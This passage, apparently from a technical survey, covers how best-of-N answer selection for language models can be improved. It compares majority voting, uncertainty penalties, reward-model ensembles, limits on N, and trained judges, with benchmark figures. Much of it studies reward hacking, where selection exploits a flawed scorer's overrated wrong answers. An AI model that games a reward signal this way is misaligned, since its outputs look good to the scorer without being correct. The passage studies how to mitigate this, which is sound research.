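Bay and Yearick measured this limit on 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At least one solution was correct for 88% of the problems, but voting for the most common answer levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 samples. The model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts, so over half of the problems the vote got right were ones the model solved less than half the time. The vote could still succeed on these because the wrong answers were scattered.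 On GSM8K, with 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least one solution was correct for 100% of the problems, but the vote levelled off at 87%.

A score-weighted vote has a similar limit. In a very large pool, an answer's total is proportional to the probability of sampling it times its average score. A correct answer with a probability of 5% and an average score of 0.9 gets 0.045. A wrong answer with a probability of 40% and an average score of 0.12 gets 0.048 and wins, although the reward model rates it far lower. More samples make this outcome more certain, which fits the plateau that Brown and colleagues found in weighted voting.

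Voting works poorly on hard multiple-choice questions because the wrong answers are spread over only a few options. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models and compared a vote over all 64 with a single answer. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

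Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than its solve rate, so a question that the model gets right 5% of the time counts as harmed but loses at most 5 points. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points. The high share of harmed questions therefore doesn't show that voting was a bad policy for these models overall, but it does show that a small average gain can hide losses on most questions.

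High agreement wasn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, their shared answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than when its samples agreed less. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepted the most common answer from 8 samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. It used about a third fewer samples but was no more accurate than always voting over all 64.

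Llama's single-answer accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the Qwen results are more informative. The study tested no reward model, so it can't show whether reward scores would have led to correct answers on the harmed questions. Larger models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently worded versions of the same financial questions, and 60% of the errors came with at least 80% consistency. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) explains that when samples are correlated, extra votes can add confidence to a shared error.

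### Answers that do not match word for word

Like majority vote, all these rules need final answers that a program can compare. If the program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, it splits their votes, so a well-supported answer can look rare and Best-of-Majority might drop it. When results are poor, it is worth checking a sample of the answer groups by hand before blaming the rule.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, compare answers by meaning instead of requiring an exact match. They turn each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), average the embeddings, and return the answer whose embedding is closest to the average. With Qwen2.5-3B, this scored an average of 57.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for majority vote. The basic method uses no reward model, but the average can be weighted, so reward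 scores could be used as weights. The method still fails when most candidates give wrong answers with the same meaning, and two short answers can have similar embeddings even when only one is correct.

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) trains a small ranking model instead of setting the formula by hand. The model combines five features, including how common an answer is, how close it is in meaning to the others and how consistent the reasoning behind it is. On three datasets, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than plain voting. A reward score could be a sixth feature, though the ranking model would need new labelled data if the generator changed.

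### When to trust which signal

How to combine reward scores with agreement among candidates depends on how much agreement correct answers usually get and how often a high-scoring answer without agreement is correct. Both are measurable on the labelled pools used to test a selector.

| What the labelled pools show | What to use |
|---|---|
| The correct answer is usually the most common, and scores add little | Majority vote |
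| The correct answer usually has several supporters but is often not the most common | A combined rule |
| The correct answer has one or two supporters, and top scorers without support are usually right | Best-of-N |
| The correct answer has one or two supporters, and top scorers without support are usually wrong | A better scorer or generator |
| Many candidates share a wrong answer that also scores highly | A better scorer or generator |

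Among the combined rules, a score-weighted vote suits scores that behave like probabilities. Majority-of-the-Bests is safer when only the ranking is trustworthy.

Most real workloads mix easy and hard problems, and the solve rate of a new problem is unknown. The selector can measure how widely the answers are scattered, so the labelled pools should be split by the share of candidates that give the most common answer. The combined rule should be the default if it is right more often than best-of-N on the problems where the two disagree. If best-of-N does better in pools where no answer has more than, say, 10% of the candidates, the selector can switch to it for those pools, provided that the advantage also appears on the problems held out for the final measurement.

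## Restraining the selector: penalties for uncertain scores and limits on N

Another group of remedies, which also suits proofs and essays, restrains the selector so that a single extreme score has less influence on the result. Some penalise scores that are likely to be wrong, some keep the output close to what the generator normally writes, and others limit the number of candidates.

### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar solutions

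The method that Yu and colleagues call caution lowers the scores of solutions that look unfamiliar. It works as follows:

1. Sample ordinary solutions from the generator on a set of training problems. They need no labels.
2. Run each solution through the reward model and record its internal features, the numbers that an intermediate layer computes on the way to the score.
3. Train a small second network to predict these features from the problem and the solution.
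4. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. This error tends to be small for solutions like those in step 1 and large for unusual ones.
5. Return the candidate with the highest value of

reward score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues first rescale both quantities to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

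Suppose candidate A has a reward score of 1.6 and a prediction error of 0.2, while candidate B has a score of 2.4 and an error of 2.5. Best-of-N returns B. Subtracting λ = 0.8 times the error from each score gives A 1.44 and B 0.40, so the penalized method returns A. This helps if B is an overrated mistake but hurts if B is a correct solution reached by an unusual route.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the second network only on solutions to GSM8K problems, so MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard were unfamiliar to it. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

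| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On both unfamiliar benchmarks, selecting by the penalty alone worked best. Adding the reward score halved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

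The penalty alone also did better than chance on BIG-Bench Hard, reaching 22.1% at N = 512. A single draw can't be more than 17.3% accurate, the lowest of the three selectors' peaks, because all three return the same solution at N = 1. Used alone, the penalty picks the solution that looks most typical, so it resembles majority vote and probably has the same weakness when the generator's typical solution is wrong.

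The combined score compares less favorably with best-of-N when best-of-N uses its own best N. It is still more accurate on GSM8K, at 81.1% against 79.3%. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the combined score at N = 512 is less accurate than the reward model alone with a well-chosen smaller N.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular form, and in one example the solution that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and was not in that form. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most solutions contain the right answer but some present it incorrectly, and the penalty filters those out. The low accuracy on MATH-500 also suggests that formatting or length limits caused many of the errors, since voting reached 45% there with a Llama model of only 1 billion parameters. Repeating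 the test with an answer checker that tolerates different formats would show how much of the gain remains.

The method doesn't need careful tuning. In a separate test on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the weight on the penalty from 0, the reward score alone, to 1, the penalty alone. Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% at 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. Accuracy never rose above 74.9% when the second network predicted the features of a randomly initialised network, as in the original version of this technique. A larger second network had about half the training error of a lightweight one, but selection accuracy was 80.2% instead of 82.2%, apparently because the larger network also predicted the features of unusual solutions well.

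Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty improves on best-of-N in a simplified model where the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features. The method depends on this assumption. If the reward model overrates a mistake that the generator makes often, a solution containing that mistake looks familiar and gets almost no penalty.

### Using several reward models

Ensembles are an older way to estimate uncertainty. Several reward models score each candidate, and disagreement between them suggests that the score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The table applies each method to two candidates, using invented scores from three models.

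| Candidate | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The average selects B, because two high scores outweigh one low one. The other two rules select A. Taking the lowest score protects against an overrated solution as long as at least one model does not overrate it.

Models that share training data or a base model often make the same mistakes, so their scores can agree even when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and that they work better when their members are pre-trained separately. Separate pre-training takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one model.

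Even fine-tuned copies need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a compromise in which one shared network has several small output layers, each producing its own score, and the selector uses the lowest. This takes much less memory and computation, but the output layers all depend on the same features, so a mistake in those features can affect every score.

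### Keeping the output close to the generator's

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that reward hacking arises because N sets both the number of candidates and how far the output can move from what the generator normally writes. Best-of-N can make a solution up to N times as likely as in a single draw, including a rare one that the reward model overrates.

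Their method uses a separate parameter, β, to limit this movement:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight max(0, score − c)/β, choosing the cut-off c so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw new candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or a final random draw if N candidates pass without an acceptance.

Suppose the first pool has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and these five scores are equally common among the new candidates. The table shows how often the method returns a candidate with each score.

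| β | Cut-off c | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 34% | 26% | 18% | 14% | 6% |

These weights give the best trade-off between a high average score and a small chi-squared divergence from the generator. This divergence is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the generator's solutions. Huang and colleagues also halve this average. Squaring penalizes large increases in probability especially heavily.

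For scores between 0 and 1, the method can make no solution more than about (1 + β)/β times as likely as it was before selection, however large N is. With β = 0.1, the limit is 11. If one solution in 10,000 is a mistake that the reward model greatly overrates, the method returns such a mistake at most about 0.1% of the time, while best-of-N with 100,000 candidates would almost always return one.

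In an experiment on GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed β and a large enough N, the method's performance stays above a guaranteed level, though it can still decline towards that level.

### Is best-of-N suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues also conclude that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with the best possible N. They measure the reward model by ε², its mean squared error on the generator's solutions, and the result by its expected quality. Let C measure how far the generator is from an ideal one that writes only good solutions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case loss of quality is

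(C × ε²)^(1/3) for best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and (C × ε²)^(1/2) for their method.

If C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, the two rates are 0.10 and 0.03. No method can improve on the second rate by more than a constant factor.

Sriraman and Block dispute the choice of measures. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which candidate best-of-N selects. Most reward models for open-ended tasks also learn from comparisons, so the true quality may have no meaningful numerical value. They instead use the pairwise error, roughly how often the reward model misranks two ordinary solutions. They judge the selected solution by its win rate, the probability that it beats a random one from the generator, with ties counting half. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

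The two measures differ most when a few solutions are far better than the rest. Suppose 1% of solutions have a quality of 1, another 9% have 0.1 and the rest have 0. Returning a solution from the second group instead of the first loses 90% of the quality but lowers the win rate only from 99.5% to 94.5%. Huang's measure is better if exceptional solutions are worth much more, and the win rate is better if people can only say which of two solutions they prefer.

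The dispute disappears when answers are either right or wrong, because expected quality is then accuracy, and each extra point of accuracy adds exactly half a point to the win rate. Both papers imply that best-of-N is optimal in this case if N is well chosen. Most of the mathematics experiments are of this kind, so the theory gives little reason to expect the chi-squared method to beat a well-tuned best-of-N there. Sriraman and Block, who is a coauthor of both papers, report that tuned best-of-N mostly did better or needed fewer samples in Huang's experiments.

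Optimality here refers to the worst case, and the guarantee can still be weak. When answers are either right or wrong, the recommended N under Huang's bound is roughly (1/p) × log(1/ε), where p is the solve rate, and the loss is at most about √(Nε²), again ignoring constants. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.1, N is about 46 and the loss is at most about 0.07. With the same ε and p = 0.001, N is about 4,600 and the loss can be as high as about 0.68.

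Since best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and returning a random one from the N/M with the highest scores, rounding N/M up. If M = 16, the selector picks at random from the top 64 of 1,024 candidates. When N is no larger than M, this method is the same as ordinary best-of-N.

This is the threshold selector described earlier, with the threshold set by rank. In the example with three score bands, the middle 19% of candidates were correct 40% of the time and the top 1% only 10% of the time. With a very large pool, the variant is correct 18% of the time for M = 2, 38.5% for M = 5 and 10% for M = 100. Best-of-N peaks at about 35%, near N = 15. The variant therefore removes the danger of drawing too many candidates, but M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where this protection isn't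 needed.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) show in *Best-of-Tails* that choosing the top scorer works well when extreme scores are rare (a light tail) but requires caution when they are more common (a heavy tail). Their method measures the tail with the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how far the highest values spread out, and adjusts the restraint to match, using a family of penalties that includes both the KL and chi-squared divergences. It improved on fixed strategies across a range of generators and reward models in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

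Yano and colleagues point out, however, that best-of-N can keep improving even when the scores overall have a heavy tail, provided that correct solutions dominate the tail. The spread of unlabelled scores can't show whether they do.

### Tuning N with labelled problems

Limiting N is the simplest restraint. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, provide an algorithm called HedgeTune for finding the best N from solutions with both a reward score and a true quality score. It converts each reward score to u, the share of the generator's solutions that score lower. If g(u) is the average true quality at that rank, the algorithm solves

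average over u of [g(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1)] = 0.

The left side is the rate at which expected quality changes with N, so it is zero at a peak.

It is also zero at a trough. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that quality has at most one turning point as N grows, but this isn't true for every reward model. In the three-band example, suppose the top 0.01% of candidates were all correct and the other bands stayed the same. Accuracy would peak at 35% near N = 15, fall to 14% near N = 350 and then rise towards 100%. A root-finding program could return the trough instead of the peak. Plotting the whole curve from a labelled pool avoids this.

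HedgeTune is more useful for soft best-of-N, which selects a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. In an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5% of responses. Once N reached about 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved roughly 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N.

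They also tested reward models with 44 million parameters on 800 general instructions, with 12,600 responses to each. A larger reward model supplied the true quality scores. When quality rose and then fell, choosing the right N or λ restored it to its peak. When the small reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore its scores.

Using the same N for every problem is still a compromise, because the N with the best average accuracy can be far too large for some problems.

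### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues address this by deciding separately for each problem when to stop generating candidates, without using labels. As candidates arrive, they fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher average contains the correct solutions. If the other distribution has the wider spread, they use both in the turning-point formula and stop once the number of candidates reaches the estimated turning point. They always generate at least 32 candidates, and return the one with the highest score.

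The table shows the results with a maximum of 8,192 candidates. Yano and colleagues used the answer key to identify the reward-hacking cases.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Reward-hacking cases, no stopping | Reward-hacking cases, early stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
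| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule cuts computation by a fifth to a third with almost no change in overall accuracy, but it prevents only part of the reward hacking. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, always stopping at 32 candidates would have given only 33.5% overall but 15.7% on those cases, so the rule often stopped too late or not at all.

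In about 11% of cases, wrong solutions score higher on average, contrary to the rule's assumption, so the rule treats them as the correct ones. In most of these cases, wrong solutions also have the wider spread, and the rule never stops, although every extra candidate makes the result worse. In the rest, which are 1.4% of all cases, correct solutions have the wider spread, and the rule may stop before accuracy recovers. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least 1 reduces this 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of cases where stopping could help from 70.8% to 57.2%.

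Very hard problems cause a different error. If the solve rate is 0.001, the first 32 candidates include a correct one only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the two fitted distributions describe two kinds of wrong solution, and the rule may stop before a correct one appears.

### Costs and remaining failures

Limiting how far the output distribution can move from the generator's also limits accuracy on very hard problems. If no solution can become more than M times as likely as in a single draw, accuracy can't exceed M × p, where p is the generator's solve rate. With M = 50 and p = 0.001, the maximum is 5%, even with a perfect reward model. In the earlier example with the same solve rate and equally spread normal scores, ordinary best-of-N reached 40% with 1,000 candidates. Raising M means the selector can choose rare correct solutions more often, but also rare mistakes.

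| Method | Added cost | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | A small network to train, and two extra passes per candidate that can run in parallel | Familiar-looking mistakes, and correct solutions that look unusual |
| Ensemble of reward models | Several models to train and run, or one model with several output layers | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Chi-squared method | β to tune, and a second round of candidates | Correct solutions that are too rare for the limit |
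| Random choice from the top N/M | M to tune, but almost no computation | Correct solutions that are too rare, or a top group that is mostly wrong |
| Best-of-Tails | An estimate of the tail for each pool | Heavy tails whose cause the scores don't reveal |
| HedgeTune | Solutions with true quality scores, once for each generator and reward model | Problems that need a different N |
| Label-free stopping | Sampling in stages, which takes longer than drawing all candidates at once | Wrong solutions that score higher on average, and pools with no correct solution yet |

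## Changing the scorer: written checks, comparisons and better training data

Voting and restraint limit the damage from bad scores but don't improve the scores. If a reward model usually rates wrong solutions above correct ones, choosing a smaller N can at best bring accuracy back to that of a single randomly drawn solution. To do better, the scorer has to change. It can compare candidates instead of scoring each one alone, spend more computation on each check, or learn from better data. Sometimes a program that tests the answer can replace the scorer.

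### Reading several candidates together

An ordinary reward model scores each candidate separately. In generative selection, a language model reads the problem and several numbered candidates, writes out a comparison, and ends with the number of the best one. Large models can do this from a prompt alone, but small ones do it poorly. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, for the task (*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, 2026).

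They took 37,000 mathematics problems that this model solved less than half the time and gave the selector 2 to 16 of the model's solutions to each. At least one solution in each set was correct, but no more than half were. They trained the selector with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing a correct solution. They trained a second selector the same way on programming problems, using unit tests to determine which solutions were correct.

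The table compares the mathematics selector with majority vote, using eight candidates per problem. HMMT is another competition for strong high-school students.

| Generator | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2024, selector | AIME 2025, vote | AIME 2025, selector | HMMT 2025, vote | HMMT 2025, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.3% | 65.0% | 52.6% | 54.2% | 25.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0% | 80.8% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
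| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

On AIME, the selector leads by 2 points or less, which is within the variation between runs. On HMMT, it leads by 5 to 11 points, which is more than that variation but amounts to only two or three problems, since each competition has 30.

The selector was trained only on solutions from the smallest generator, but its skill carried over to solutions from the stronger generators. All three generators belong to the Qwen3 family, though, so solutions from another developer's model would be a harder test.

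The skill carried over less well to code. On LiveCodeBench with the smallest generator, the mathematics selector raised accuracy from 33.5% for one sample to 36.5%, and the selector trained on code reached 36.8%. Oracle selection would have reached 45.6%. With the largest generator, both selectors gained less than 1 point out of a possible 11. Training on code also carried over poorly to mathematics. On HMMT with the smallest generator, the code-trained selector scored 26.3%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the weak code results partly to the labels, because a limited set of tests passes some buggy programs and fails some correct ones.

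Reading candidates together also limits how many the scorer can compare at once. The training prompts held at most 16,000 tokens, or about 1,000 for each of 16 candidates. A larger pool has to be split into groups, and the winners are then compared in further rounds. With groups of eight, 512 candidates need three rounds. If only one candidate is correct and it wins each round 80% of the time, it wins all three about 51% of the time.

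### Judging candidates singly and in pairs

Comparing two candidates at a time keeps each prompt short. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on GSM-Plus, the altered grade-school problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and a candidate earns a point only if it wins both times. The candidate with the most points wins. A single sample from the generator was right 49.1% of the time.

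| Candidates | Majority vote | Judged singly | Judged in pairs | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 66.9% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 83.6% |

Judging eight candidates one at a time works worse than voting, because in most sets of eight the judge gives several candidates the same top score. Comparing two candidates directly can separate them even when both look acceptable alone. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for 8 candidates and 4,950 for 100.

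Repeating a comparison can make a weak judge more reliable. Suppose the judge prefers the correct candidate with probability 1/2 + σ, and repeated votes are independent. The probability that the majority of r votes is wrong is then at most

e^(−2rσ²).

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured an average σ of 0.40 on hard MATH problems, and at that value, 15 votes bring the bound below 1%. For a judge that evaluated software fixes by reading only the fixes, σ was 0.04, and reaching the same bound takes about 1,440 votes.

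Votes from one model on one pair aren't independent, and if the judge is usually wrong about a pair, more votes make the wrong choice more likely. On SWE-bench Verified with fixes from GPT-5.4 nano, one vote per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2% and fifteen gave 75.9%. Going from one vote to fifteen nearly doubled the total cost per task, from $0.97 to $1.85.

A learned judge was unnecessary on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. The first plan was right 59.5% of the time. Choosing among five plans with the learned judge raised this to 99.0%. A program that checks plans also reached 99.0% and used about a sixth of the tokens.

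On software fixes from Gemma-4-31B, pairwise judging solved 61.0% of tasks, while choosing the shortest fix solved 62.8%. Choosing the shortest fix isn't a safe rule in general, because on another generator's fixes it solved only 29.4% of tasks, far below the 53.8% from choosing at random.

Choosing candidates by comparison lowered the success rate on CommonGen, which asks for text that includes a given set of concepts. The first candidate succeeded 80.5% of the time and the selected one 73.0%. Judging each candidate on its own gave 80.7%, so the comparisons caused the loss. The judge's preferences didn't match the requirement to include every concept.

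### A model checking its own answers

The model that generates the solutions can also judge them. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and check each solution up to 50 times. In every check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors. A solution's score was the share of checks that found it correct. If the top three scores were within 5% of one another and the answers differed, the model compared each pair of those solutions 100 times.

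The table gives the number of questions answered correctly in a single run.

| Benchmark | Questions | One sample | Majority vote | Checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench, mathematics | 200 | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench, reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, the checks alone did slightly worse than majority vote, by 3 questions. The top three candidates averaged scores of nearly 90%, so the checks barely separated them. Adding the comparisons put the method 7 questions ahead of majority vote.

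Zhao and colleagues explain that language models often miss a mistake when they read a solution alone, but can identify it once they know where to look. The point where two solutions diverge shows where to look. In the problem about Jeff and Brad, candidates 1 and 2 both reach 5x = 100, but candidate 1 then gets x = 20 and candidate 2 gets x = 25. A judge with both solutions only needs to check that step. Candidates 2 and 4 make the same mistake, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Comparison should therefore help most when wrong solutions contain different mistakes.

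The judge still has to be good enough to settle the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of one correct and one wrong solution from cases that were hard for their method. Of two models from 2024, GPT-4o chose the correct solution 43% of the time, worse than guessing, and o1-preview did so 84.5% of the time.

Self-checking sometimes found very rare correct solutions. On one AIME problem, only 1 of the 200 solutions was right, while 124 shared the same wrong answer. The correct solution scored 98%, and none of the 124 scored above 36%.

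On questions where at least one candidate was correct, accuracy also rose with the number of candidates, even though the judge had more wrong solutions to reject. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is rigorous and easy to verify. In terms of the earlier theory, the highest score among correct solutions rose faster than the highest score among wrong ones. This analysis excluded questions that majority vote answered correctly, so it describes the harder cases.

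On LiveBench's 44 olympiad questions, the method got one fewer right than majority vote, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the unusual format of those questions. Checking each of 200 solutions fifty times used about 130 million tokens, which cost $650 for one AIME question at the time. Dropping poor candidates after 10 checks would cut this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge would cut it to $12. With Flash, the method got 7 of the 15 AIME questions right, but it got only 456 right on MATH, fewer than majority vote.

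### Training on the generator's own solutions

A scorer is more likely to be familiar with a generator's mistakes if it has trained on them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training three copies of Qwen3-32B as generative reward models. One trained on solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, the generator to be improved, one on solutions by a weaker Llama model, and one on solutions by the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each copy then supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning.

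| Source of rewards | Generator's average accuracy on five competitions |
|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B without extra training | 41.9% |
| Trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions | 41.1% |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4% |
| Trained on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions | 43.4% |

All three reward models became more accurate on held-out solutions from their own training source, but only the one whose source matched the generator was more useful than the untrained model. A scorer therefore needs to be accurate on the solutions it will judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports that higher accuracy on familiar data doesn't necessarily produce a better generator.

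These results come from training the generator with reinforcement learning, which gradually moves its solutions away from the reward model's training data. Best-of-N keeps the generator fixed, so matching data is easier to collect, but the size of the benefit there has to be tested separately.

Matched training data also can't make up for a weak judge. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on its own solutions, the generator reached 37.8%, compared with 38.8% when the same judge had no extra training. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a selector that was just as small, and it did improve. It could compare candidates, which may be easier than judging one solution alone.

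### Better labels for steps

Process models also have trouble with solutions in which a mistake is later corrected. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three process models on solutions with correct final answers.

| Process model | Accepts solutions without errors | Accepts solutions with a corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
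| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on steps after the first error as well as before it. A language model labeled the data, marking a step wrong if it built on a mistake and correct if it fixed the mistake or started a sound new approach.

With 64 candidates on MATH-500, their model reached 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the best of five other process models. On AIME 2024, it tied with Math-Shepherd at 8 of 30 problems. Part of its lead on MATH-500 may come from training data that included the generator's own solutions.

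A fairer test used the same training solutions with two kinds of labels. The scorer trained on the new labels reached 78.6%, and the one trained on rollout labels reached 76.0%. The gap was larger on solutions from a Llama generator that neither scorer had trained on, where they reached 51.8% and 43.6%. The rollout labels also took about 23,000 GPU-hours to produce.

The opposite error, accepting wrong steps, does more damage in large pools of candidates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* traces it partly to unbalanced training data. In the PRM800K dataset, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14% of the solutions are. On PRMBench, a test of step judgements, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process model accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones.

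The proposed remedy trains on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong, using the Bradley-Terry loss. It creates more wrong examples without new labels by placing a later step from a solution too early. In the Jeff and Brad problem, "Jeff gets 4 × 20 = 80" would count as wrong immediately after 5x = 100, because the solution has not yet shown that x is 20. This increased the training data from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000.

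The share of wrong steps that the model accepted fell from 69% to 47%, and best-of-N accuracy improved by up to 33%. But 47% is still high. If 10% of candidate solutions were correct, and a checker accepted all of those and 47% of the wrong ones, only about 19% of the solutions it accepted would be correct, compared with 14% if it accepted 69% of the wrong ones. The early-step trick may also teach the model to penalise correct solutions that skip routine steps.

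### How much data, and from where

The amount of training data can determine whether selection helps or hurts. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to open a drawer or slide a plate. At each moment, the selector chose among N slightly altered copies of the arm's planned action. The scorer had learned from pairs of action sequences, with synthetic labels marking the better one in each pair. Performance is the total true reward.

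| Selection | Drawer | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| One altered action, no selection | 755 | 878 |
| Best of 16, scorer trained on 500 pairs | 530 | 375 |
| Perfect scorer | 898 | 1,111 |

With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, selecting among N actions did worse than taking one unselected action on both tasks when N was 16 or more, and on the plate task when N was as low as 4. With 2,000 pairs, selection did better than one unselected action at every N. The pattern resembles best-of-N with language models, but these scorers were small networks, so the numbers of pairs don't carry over to language models.

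The source of the pairs also mattered. In a related test, a planner drew 256 action sequences and executed their average, weighted heavily towards the highest-scoring ones. The scorer trained on 500 drawer pairs ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own sequences had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Bakshi and Bose then replaced half of the 500 pairs with pairs from the planner's own attempts, and the reward rose from 504 to 834.

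Accurate labels weren't enough either. One of the researchers labelled 300 drawer pairs, found 55 too close to call, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. With the resulting scorer, the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs of hard search. When the researchers labelled all 300 pairs by the true ranking, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they used only the clear pairs, even with the true ranking.

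A best-of-N selector has to make these close choices among the top candidates in a pool. This suggests spending part of the labelling budget on high-scoring candidates from the current generator, including pairs that are hard to tell apart. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they gave labellers high-scoring wrong solutions.

### When no answer key exists

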